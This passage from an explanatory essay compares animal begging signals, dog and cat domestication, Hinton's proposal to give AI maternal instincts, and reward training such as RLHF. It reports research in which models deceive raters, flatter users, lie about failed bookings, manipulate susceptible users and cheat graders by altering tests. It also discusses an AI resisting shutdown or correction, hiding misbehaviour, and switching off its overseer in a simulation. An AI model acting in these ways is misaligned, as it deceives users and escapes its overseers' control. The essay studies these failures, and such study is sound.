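The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves facing a person. The median dog raised its eyebrows ten times in two minutes and the median wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. The setting may explain part of the difference, because the dogs were alone in kennels while the wolves lived in groups in animal parks.

### A muscle older than dogs

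Later dissections of the dog's other wild relatives suggest that the wolf has changed rather than the dog. A comparison of only dogs and wolves can't show which of the two has changed.

| Animal | Number dissected | Number with the eyebrow muscle | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 5 or 6 | Kaminski and colleagues |
| Grey wolf | 4 | 0 (traces only) | Kaminski and colleagues |
| African wild dog | 1 | 1 | Heather Smith's team |
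| Coyote | 10 | 10 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Four South American species | 12 | 12 | de Souza-Junior and colleagues |

Scientific American's *Puppy-Dog Eyes in Wild Canines Spark Rethink on Dog Evolution* reports that the muscle in an African wild dog from Phoenix Zoo was similar in size to a domestic dog's. Anne Burrows, who co-wrote the 2019 study, wondered in response whether the muscles were ancient and wolves had lost them.

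Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, reached that conclusion from coyotes. They also checked whether the coyotes had inherited the muscle by interbreeding with dogs, and found no significant dog ancestry in the four animals whose DNA they could analyse. De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found the muscle in South American species whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs nine to ten million years ago, long before people domesticated dogs within the last few tens of thousands of years. The simpler explanation is that the wolf lineage lost the muscle once, rather than that all the others gained it separately.

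Human preference could still have played a part. Dogs may descend from an extinct wolf population, and nobody knows whether those wolves had the muscle. If they had lost it, dogs must have regained it. De Souza-Junior and colleagues also cite evidence that dogs' facial muscles contain more fast-acting fibres than wolves' do, so domestication may have changed how the muscles work without creating a new one.

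It is also uncertain whether dogs raise their eyebrows to communicate. An earlier study by Kaminski and others, *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs*, found that dogs raised them more when a person faced them than when the person's back was turned, but that showing the dogs food made no difference.

In *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021) then compared dogs waiting for a reward from a person with dogs waiting for one from a machine. The 21 pet dogs raised their eyebrows more often at the machine. Only 6 per cent of the eyebrow raises occurred without an eye movement, so dogs may raise their eyebrows as a side effect of looking around. However, the dogs always faced the machine first and may have been less excited by the time they faced the person.

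If Bremhorst and her colleagues are right, the raised eyebrow is a cue, like the deer's limp, and didn't evolve to influence people.

### People decide which animals breed

In Kaminski's account, people gave more care to dogs with expressive eyebrows, and those dogs left more puppies. Even if that is how the trait became common, people were choosing which dogs would have descendants. A shelter dog adopted today usually can't pass the trait on, because shelters routinely neuter dogs they rehome. Kaminski and colleagues accept that the preference can still drive evolution only if adopted dogs can breed.

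Neutering may even select against the animals that are best at winning people over. A review of John Bradshaw's book *Cat Sense* (2013) discusses this possibility for cats. Suppose that 80 of every 100 cats are friendly pets and 20 are wary strays, and that people neuter nine in ten of the pets but none of the strays. Eight pets and 20 strays can still breed. If their litters are equally large, the strays, a fifth of all the cats, will produce about 71 per cent of the kittens. To the extent that friendliness is inherited, each generation would be a little less friendly than it would have been without neutering.

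People's preferences can directly harm animals bred for their looks. People tend to prefer pets with large eyes and infant-like faces. This preference may help a dog with expressive eyebrows, but breeders have exaggerated infant-like features much further in pugs and Persian cats, whose flattened faces can make it hard for them to breathe. An animal can't limit how far breeders exaggerate a feature that people like.

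People also decide how many animals to keep. Shelter Animals Count, an organisation that collects records from American shelters, estimated that 5.8 million cats and dogs entered shelters and rescue groups in 2024, and that shelters put down roughly 600,000. Some of those put down were too ill or dangerous to rehome, but others had no one to take them. An animal may appeal to a visitor who stops at its cage, but it cannot influence how many people come or how much room the shelter has.

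Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) makes a similar point about neutering. The essay describes cats as surprisingly successful at getting people to serve their interests. But cats can't take part when people discuss neutering and put social pressure on owners, or when vets organise to make it easier. A cat's purr influences only the people who live with it, while the decisions that affect cats most come from people discussing cats in general.

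Neutering can protect a cat from some diseases, and it reduces the number of unwanted kittens. But biologists measure the benefits of begging by counting surviving descendants, and by that measure a neutered cat gains nothing from its owner's care. No parent bird in the earlier cases feeds a chick well and also prevents it from ever breeding.

### Are housecats a model for aligning AI?

Some people who write about AI have argued that housecats are the best example of a weak party aligning a strong one, or getting it to adopt the weak party's interests as a goal. The fullest version of this argument is *Humor?*, a half-joking post on the forum LessWrong. It proposes training AI systems to guard grain stores alongside wildcats, in the hope that the systems will come to care about cats as people did. The author doesn't expect this plan to work as written, but defends the argument behind it.

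According to the post, the evolution of cats was unusual because people came to care about the animals themselves. Pigs and chickens became numerous because people wanted to eat them, which was terrible for each animal. The post also argues that people's care for cats has grown with human knowledge. Ancient people gave cats food and shelter, while modern owners also buy them laser toys and pay for MRI scans. If concern for a weaker party can survive such a large increase in the stronger party's abilities, an AI's concern for people might too.

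The comparison is right in some respects. Cats aren't related to people and can't force them to do anything, yet many owners go to great trouble and expense for their cats. One reader of Why Evolution Is True said they knew a cat's purr was a ploy but didn't mind because they loved the cat. So understanding a signal doesn't always lead the more intelligent party to ignore it.

Some of people's past mistreatment of cats was deliberate, although the post describes it as "skill issues", meaning that people wanted to treat cats well but didn't know how. In ancient Egypt, the post's own example of early kindness to cats, people bred millions of them for sacrifice, according to the review of Bradshaw's book. One reply to the post points out that people in the Middle Ages burned live cats for fun. Others mention neutering, flat-faced breeds, and cats that spend their whole lives indoors. The post's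 author concedes that confinement may be unpleasant for cats but says they still do far better than cows or chickens.

As that reply shows, the argument's main weakness is that it is based on one of the species that did best. People have domesticated many animals and driven others extinct, and most of them fared worse than cats. Estimating how a weaker species is likely to fare would require counting all of these cases.

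The other cases also weaken the claim that care grows with knowledge. While vets were learning to scan cats, farmers were learning to raise chickens by the tens of thousands in a single shed, so people became better at exploiting livestock as well as at caring for pets. Pigs squeal when they are hungry or hurt, and people can hear that they are distressed, but this hasn't led people to treat them like pets. How people treat a species seems to depend more on what they want from it than on how well it can signal.

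## Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

How people treat other species depends largely on what people want, and Geoffrey Hinton proposes shaping what AI wants. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, expects AI to become much more intelligent than people. He thinks it could then take control if it wanted to, so he proposes that developers keep it from wanting to by giving it something like a mother's care for her baby.

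Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes Hinton's prediction that any smart AI agent will soon try to stay alive and get more control. His model for avoiding this was a baby controlling its mother.

Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, gives a fuller version of the argument from an interview:

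1. Evolution put a great deal of work into letting babies control their mothers, so that the babies would survive.
2. It did this by building a lot into the mother. She can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it.
3. People can build an AI that cares more about them than about itself.
4. Such an AI could rewrite its own code and stop caring, but it won't want to, because that would harm the people it cares about. Most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts for the same reason.
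5. If one AI mother turns against people, the other AI mothers may be able to control it.

Hinton was tentative about the proposal, telling Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months and hadn't read all the earlier work. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really" (Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*). In May 2026 he was still complaining that nobody was putting much effort into making AI care about people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

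He returned to the subject in Vienna on 23 October 2026, in a lecture announced as "Is AI Like us and will it like us?" (TU Wien Informatics, *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). According to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026), he called for choosing training data carefully, cultivating care in AI and regulating it. Kronen Zeitung headlined its report, *KI-Pionier* (2026), with the claim that superintelligence is only ten years away.

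### Control and care

Hinton conflates the claim that the baby's signals control the mother with the claim that she cares about the baby, which she may do whether or not it signals.

A parent can care about a baby without being controlled by it. When a baby screams during a vaccination, its mother holds it still because she wants it to be healthy. Crying can also make a parent act without addressing what the baby needs. Someone who only wants the noise to stop can shut the door, and a few parents shake the baby.

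The same could happen with an AI. Suppose people tell it to shut down, and it predicts that they will be worse off without it. It would stop if it were under their control, but if it only cared about them, it might keep running for their own good. Most of Hinton's argument is about care. He told Zhao that people should stop thinking of themselves as the boss, and his reason for expecting the AI to leave its own code alone doesn't involve signals.

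Like the parent in Godfray's model, a caring AI would still have reason to respond to signals as long as people could tell it something about their needs that it didn't already know.

### What kept mothers responding

Maternal instincts didn't evolve only for the baby's benefit. In Hamilton's theory, selection favours a mother who values her child's survival half as much as her own, so an AI that cares more about people than about itself would need a stronger instinct than the theory predicts for mothers. Real mothers' feelings don't follow this fraction exactly, and many would die for their child. But selection also led mothers to wean their young, and some birds to favour the stronger chick when food is short. Developers who copied parental instincts faithfully would copy these limits too.

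Parents kept responding to their young over the generations because they shared genes with them and because parents who ignored their young left fewer descendants. An AI shares no genes with the people it serves, and a sufficiently capable one may not need them to have successors.

In training, a signal that depends on what happens to people would have to take the place of shared genes. Balogh shows why with a program that learns in a small artificial world and is rewarded only for its own task. Reversing every label for what harmed or helped others did not change what the program learned. This follows almost directly from how the program is rewarded, and Balogh accepts that richer training might produce care in other ways. An article on illuminem suggests rewarding AI for human well-being rather than for completing tasks. But such a signal would depend on someone's measurement of how people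 are doing, whereas natural selection acted on whether children actually survived.

Developers could also select for care deliberately, and much faster than evolution did, by testing models for it and discarding those that fail. But companies now mostly keep the models that are most capable and sell best. Hinton made this point himself in May 2026, Lichtenberg reports. He compared the race between AI companies to the conflicts between bands of apes that made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others, and he expected the race to produce AI that isn't nice to people.

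Maternal instincts could also evolve despite failures, because when one mother neglected her young, others carried on the species. Developers can discard a model that behaves badly in a test, but they may not be able to correct one that has already taken control.

### Would an AI choose to keep caring?

Hinton's argument about rewriting is stronger than it may first appear, because an AI that cares about people would judge any change to its goals by its current ones, and so would see caring less as a bad outcome. But the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, including a mistaken one. An AI that understood caring for people as keeping them safe might keep them indoors, as many owners do with cats, and would have the same reason to resist its developers' attempts to correct it.

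The argument also requires the AI's care for people to outweigh anything it could gain by dropping that care. Suppose that by rewriting itself, an AI would gain 5 units for its own projects and people would lose 2. If it weighs people's losses four times as heavily as its own gains, their loss counts as 8 against its gain of 5, so it leaves its code alone. If it weighs them equally, it rewrites itself. If it becomes more capable and could gain 10 units while people still lose 2, it rewrites itself even with the fourfold weight.

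Nor does the argument cover changes that the AI doesn't choose. Further training could weaken its care without its ever deciding to care less.

Hinton allows for some failures. At Ai4 he said that "most" of these AI mothers would want to keep their instincts, and he relies on them to restrain the rest. That works only if they don't all fail together. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AI systems, and each has a one-in-ten chance of turning against people. The chance that six or more turn is about one in 7,000 if the failures are independent, but one in ten if all ten systems share a flaw from the same training.

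It is also unclear whose mother the AI would be. A mother usually puts her own child ahead of other people's, and an AI that put its own users first could harm everyone else. Hinton told Zhao that he finds talk of aligning AI with human values confusing, because people's values conflict. His proposal has the same problem, since even a mother who loves all her children equally must decide what to do when they want different things.

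### Can software have an instinct?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) summarises the argument that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that this doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change. In a reply included in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, the writers agree with Thagard but don't think biochemistry is the whole problem. They add that simulated emotion is strategic.

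The objection about chemistry seems the weaker one. In the mouse experiments, oxytocin helped females learn to respond to pup calls but seemed to matter much less once they had learned, so another kind of training might produce similar behaviour without hormones. Thagard's worry about changing incentives is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on what the AI is made of.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects Hinton's description of AI systems as beings. In a rebuttal that Lichtenberg quotes, Marcus calls them "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Hinton's proposal could work without the AI feeling anything, as long as it reliably acted as if it cared. But if Marcus is right, a model that plays a caring mother in one conversation might play a different character in the next.

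According to illuminem, the computer scientist Yann LeCun replied to Hinton that AI should have both "submission to humans" and "empathy" hard-wired into it. An AI with both would still need a rule for cases where they conflict, such as when it is ordered to shut down.

### The mother you can't fire

Boran's own objection is that the proposal is sexist, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. Boran quotes Hinton's reason for preferring AI mothers to AI assistants, "you can't fire your mother". Hinton meant this as an advantage, but it also worries people who fear that care could become domination. At the same conference, he said that a superintelligent AI might manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering the equivalent of sweets.

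Parents also control their children, but children grow up and take charge of their own lives. People might never catch up with a superintelligent AI, so its authority over them could be permanent. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Hinton accepts that people would no longer be in charge. He thinks they will lose control anyway once AI is much more intelligent than they are, so the most they can do is make sure it cares about them. His argument holds only if someone is going to build such an AI. People who think governments can prevent this, or that people can keep control by other means, would see giving up control in advance as a large and unnecessary concession.

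### The caring-drive debate

Two years before Hinton's talk, *Recreating the caring drive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed finding the mechanism behind parental care by experiment. In a simulated world, a program would first earn reward for surviving. A weaker "baby" program would then be added, and the first program's reward would depend only on how long the baby survived. If the stronger program found inventive ways to look after the baby, researchers could examine its network, work out what produced the care, and rebuild that part to produce care for people.

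The author was encouraged that human parents and stray animals still look after their young in modern cities, which are very different from the places where their instincts evolved.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's social motives for AI safety, thought that the post credited too much to instinct. He thought infant-care instincts consist of a few simple reactions, such as finding crying mildly unpleasant, enjoying the sight of happy babies, and feeling relief from breastfeeding, and that parents learn most of the rest from their culture. He doubted that preferences such as wanting the baby to smile would generalise well to a superintelligence. An AI that wanted only smiles could get them in ways that did people no good.

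The author replied that such simple rules would fail badly in the modern world, and that parents spend about 25 years making intricate decisions for their children's long-term good. Byrnes saw no reason why the rules should fail, since crying is as unpleasant in a city as anywhere else. He added that parents can have selfish reasons for wanting their children to do well, such as support in old age.

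The study of mothers in 11 countries gives Byrnes some support, because the mothers shared simple reactions to crying of the kind he describes. But it recorded only immediate reactions, so it can't show what causes the next 25 years of care.

Byrnes also doubted that the simulation was practical. Running one sufficiently intelligent program through a single lifetime might take weeks or months, so nobody could run thousands of generations. By the time anyone could run even one such program, superhuman AI would be nearly here. The author agreed that the idea would be a dead end if care appeared only in such advanced programs.

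Another commenter pointed out that people can satisfy the wish to care for a small creature with a pet, which costs less than a child and stays infant-like for longer. A very capable AI might likewise create something that satisfied its caring drive better than people do. The author answered that it is very hard to tempt a loving mother away from a child she already has. The commenter accepted that such attachments last, but noted that people get just as attached to pets, and that pets are still poor substitutes for children because they scratch the furniture and can't be taught skills such as fishing.

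One late comment suggested skipping the simulation and telling a language model to love all humans as a parent loves their children. If Byrnes is right that most of parenting is culture, a model trained on human writing has already learned much of that culture. But it would be hard to make the instruction's effect last, because another instruction could undo it.

### Balogh's veto on harm

An AI has to learn to care before it can act as a mother, so Balogh starts a step earlier than Hinton and treats the AI as the child. A "mother" program raises it and then leaves.

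They live in a small artificial world where people sometimes ask for water. The child has two steps to serve each request, and it can bring the water, replace it if it is poisoned, or carry on with its own task, which Balogh compares to playing a video game. While the mother is present, she blocks the child's harmful choices and carries out the right action instead. Meanwhile, the child learns to score each action between 0 and 1, with lower scores for actions that lead to more harm. After the mother leaves, the child may choose only actions that score at least one half, or the highest-scoring ones if none does. Among these, it takes the one that brings it the most reward.

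The score has to account for how an action affects later steps. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, carrying on playing harms no one yet, but it leaves the child time only to replace the water or to serve it, not both. Carrying on therefore scores 0.2, while replacing the water scores 1.

Balogh compared this veto with ways of making harm less attractive. The child receives 3 units of thanks for serving someone. The table shows how large a reward it takes to make the child choose harm anyway. For the subtractions, that reward is the amount the child's own task gives per step, and for the multiplications it is a single bonus.

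| Change to the value of a harmful action | Reward above which the child chooses harm |
|---|---|
| Subtract 10 | 13 |
| Subtract 1,000 | 1,003 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 36 |
| Multiply by 0.01 | 3,391 |
| Multiply by 0.000001 | about 34 million |
| Veto | no reward is enough |

A fixed penalty works if the child's rewards have a known upper limit and the penalty is large enough. A preference can also have the same effect as a veto if it ranks every permitted action above every forbidden one, whatever the reward. Hinton's condition that AI should care more about people than about itself is therefore not enough if it only means giving people a larger weight, because care for people has to come first however much the AI could gain.

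Balogh then tested whether the child's judgement would survive further learning. This test added a second world, where the child has to answer people without saying a harmful word. Balogh trained the child's network to blur its distinction between harmless and harmful speech. A protective rule allowed each change only if the network could still make every required judgement with a margin to spare.

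Three networks trained under this rule each ran from all 162 starting points, for a total of 486 episodes. They did no avoidable harm, and in the 54 episodes where some harm was unavoidable, they did the least possible. Without a veto, 144 of the 162 starting points led to avoidable harm. Without the protective rule, one network came to permit harmful speech, and the other two sometimes forbade every action. The veto reduced the child's average return from its own task from 68.7 to 22.7.

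The 486 episodes cover every starting point in the versions of the two worlds that Balogh tested, but each lasts at most two actions. The guarantee also depends on people supplying a definition of harm, an accurate model of each action's effects, and a complete list of the situations that matter. When Balogh allowed two people to ask for water at once, the list no longer covered every case, and the veto let some harmful actions through.

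An earlier test, which Balogh had registered in advance, failed. Two of its criteria were badly designed, and one of the five runs kept causing avoidable harm. The child in that test had learned to score only the immediate effects of its actions, a problem that looking ahead solves.

Where the child learned about harm also mattered. Balogh gave it a new action that could conceal its failures to help. A child that had learned from reports of harm used this action almost constantly, and caused 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm while the reports showed none. A child that had learned from what actually happened to people didn't use it when someone would suffer as a result.

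Balogh increased the child's rewards but not its intelligence, and the guarantees assume that the child can't alter the veto or the protective rule. The results therefore don't settle Hinton's claim that an AI able to rewrite itself would choose to keep caring. In a version where the child could switch off the mother during its upbringing, it did so if the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task.

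### Does trained care carry over?

Nobody can list every situation a large language model will meet, so its care has to carry over to situations outside its training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that this can happen. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting well.

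Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test helped less, improving the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

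The two findings are compatible, because Lindsey was describing what often happens, and Kutasov and colleagues had good results with some methods and poor ones with another. Their results also suggest that developers may do better teaching an AI through reasons and stories, much as Byrnes thinks people learn to be parents, than looking for a maternal instinct to copy. Hinton told Zhao that he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and his advice to choose training data carefully fits this approach too.

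## Human approval as the signal an AI learns to seek

Developers already train AI systems to respond to a signal from people, although the signal is approval rather than crying. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has helped make chatbots polite and useful, but it has also taught some of them to win approval they haven't earned.

### How ratings become a reward

The method has three steps:

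1. An AI writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these choices.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard version, if two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer the one scoring *a* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means 73 per cent.
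3. The AI writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the AI so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers want correct answers, but people with limited time approve of answers that look correct. The reward model then gives high scores to similar answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that training can lead an AI to exploit the gaps between correctness, human approval and the reward model's scores.

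Suppose, for example, that a correct answer scores 1.4 points more than a wrong one, and a convincing argument adds 0.8 points to either. If both arguments are equally convincing, people will choose the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, so the ratings favour correct answers. But on a question that the AI can't answer, it can raise its score only by arguing better. A wrong answer with a convincing argument would also beat a correct answer without one in 35 per cent of comparisons.

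A parent that silenced its chicks without feeding them would lose them, so their calls matter to it only as evidence of what they need. But when developers train an AI on approval, they reward it for the signal itself. An answer that pleases the rater earns the same score whether or not it meets the rater's need. This is similar to a mother's reproductive success depending only on how quiet her baby was, so that sedating the baby would work as well as feeding it.

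Training on approval also reverses the usual direction of exploitation, because the AI receives the signal and can exploit the way people give it. Usually the signaller exploits the receiver, as when a cuckoo chick takes advantage of a warbler's response to begging.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of what was true or good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

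OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 2 points and raises its score from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by 3 points. If the ratings count for a tenth of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 1.5 points. If they count for half, flattery raises it by 0.5 points, and training will produce more of it. Flattery raises the total whenever the ratings count for more than 40 per cent.

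The thumbs data is a likely but unproven cause of the problem. The update also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good.

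OpenAI's checks before the release missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and trusted that result over the testers' doubts. This trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had probably helped to cause it.

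OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback helped reveal the problem, but this time staff interpreted it instead of using it directly as a reward. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over such behaviour even if users seemed to like the model.

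### Making wrong answers more convincing

Two experiments from 2024 had already shown how training on approval can go wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes an AI more accurate or only more persuasive. They trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs.

They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

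| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbots | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming | Two simple tests of each program | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the work was barely more accurate. In the first row of the table, people ended up making more mistakes than if they had tossed a coin.

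On the reading task, the trained model misled people by inventing more believable evidence, including statistics, and by contradicting itself less when it defended a wrong answer. On the programming task, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test the students thought of running. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and ran slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed the faults.

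Wen and colleagues had noticed that the students usually checked a program with a few simple tests. For programming, they therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than using human verdicts directly. This reward's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead. Their accuracy improved, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself. But developers often rely on human judgement because they can't check whether an answer is correct, and in those cases they can't reward correctness.

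Both models were small by current standards, and the people judging them had little time. More capable models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a kind of feedback that OpenAI later added to GPT-4o's training. In the study, other language models played the users who gave the ratings.

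In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking system returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In another setting, users asked for advice about harmful habits such as drug use. Most gave better ratings to sound advice, but a few preferred encouragement. The chatbot received background on each user, which for these few hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. The results were similar when the background didn't call these users gullible.

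Such targeting is hard to detect. If a chatbot behaves badly with 2 per cent of its users, a tester who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which didn't use these conversations.

The researchers first tried to prevent the manipulation by adding ordinary safety training. This did little to reduce it, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but led it to talk users out of their trips instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

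The experiment shows that an AI can learn to exploit a small minority of users who reward it for encouraging a harmful habit, if such people exist and the training includes enough of their ratings. Because the users were simulated, it can't show how many real people would do this. A parent that responds to each chick's begging can give each one what it needs, but in this experiment the same ability to treat individuals differently let the AI harm the users least able to protect themselves.

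### From pleasing people to pleasing the grader

Research in 2025 and 2026 has found a similar problem when the rater is a program. Companies now train models extensively on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass tests. A model may still learn to aim for whatever the program rewards instead of what its developers intended, even though a program can't be flattered.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and review several recent signs of it. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft solutions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated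 with that set-up.

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is seeking reward, because doing what the developers want usually earns a high score too. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore taught models that the grader favoured one style of code and the users favoured another. They wrote thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of each model on them. One copy's documents reversed the preferences described in the other's. If both copies followed the grader, they would write code in opposite styles.

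The researchers used documents because a model might not believe such odd preferences if a prompt simply stated them, or might recognise the prompt as a test. They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but it did less well with the model trained to please users.

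They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so later versions probably weren't just better at learning from the documents.

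The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
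|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

Changing the late version's beliefs about the grader had a large effect on what it did, so in one sense it was easy to steer. But it followed the grader even when it believed that its developers wanted something else. People can rely on such a model only while the grader rewards what they need. Højmark and colleagues also point out that the model may behave differently if it thinks nobody is grading it.

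These results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the other two. But a separate comparison supports the idea that training can cause reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. On one measure of coding style, this training raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

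### Rewarding people's reactions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that training should depend less on people's opinions of an AI's answers and more on what happens afterwards. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was good. Silver and Sutton call rewards of the second kind "grounded" because they measure an action's effects.

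Their main reason is that an AI can't discover ideas better than its raters' own if the raters don't recognise them as better. The proposal also addresses part of the problem Wen and colleagues found, because a convincing argument may win over someone who has three minutes to read it but won't change how a cake tastes.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting each user's goal determine the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, a program might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a score for the AI to increase. The user's satisfaction would then guide changes to the formula. If the AI began to pursue the score in a harmful way, people would show concern and the formula would change. Silver and Sutton accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", but expect people could often correct mistakes gradually.

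In a podcast, Silver described an AI that understands people's "distress signals and their happiness signals" and changes course when it upsets them. This resembles Hinton's picture of a mother responding to her baby.

Byrnes, who also took part in the debate about a caring drive, replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable AI could obtain any of these signs by other means. It could raise a step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If it were rewarded for signs of happiness, it could threaten people into giving good ratings, or alter them so that they showed more happiness and less distress.

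Byrnes thinks adjusting the formula wouldn't solve this if every available formula could be exploited in some way. He also doesn't think people could keep correcting the AI indefinitely. Developers can now switch off a model that misbehaves and train it differently, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A much more capable AI would foresee this and might hide what it was doing until developers could no longer stop it.

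This objection applies to grounded rewards as well as to ratings. A report that a cake tasted good is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe, but an AI could still learn to influence that report.

### The best answer to Byrnes

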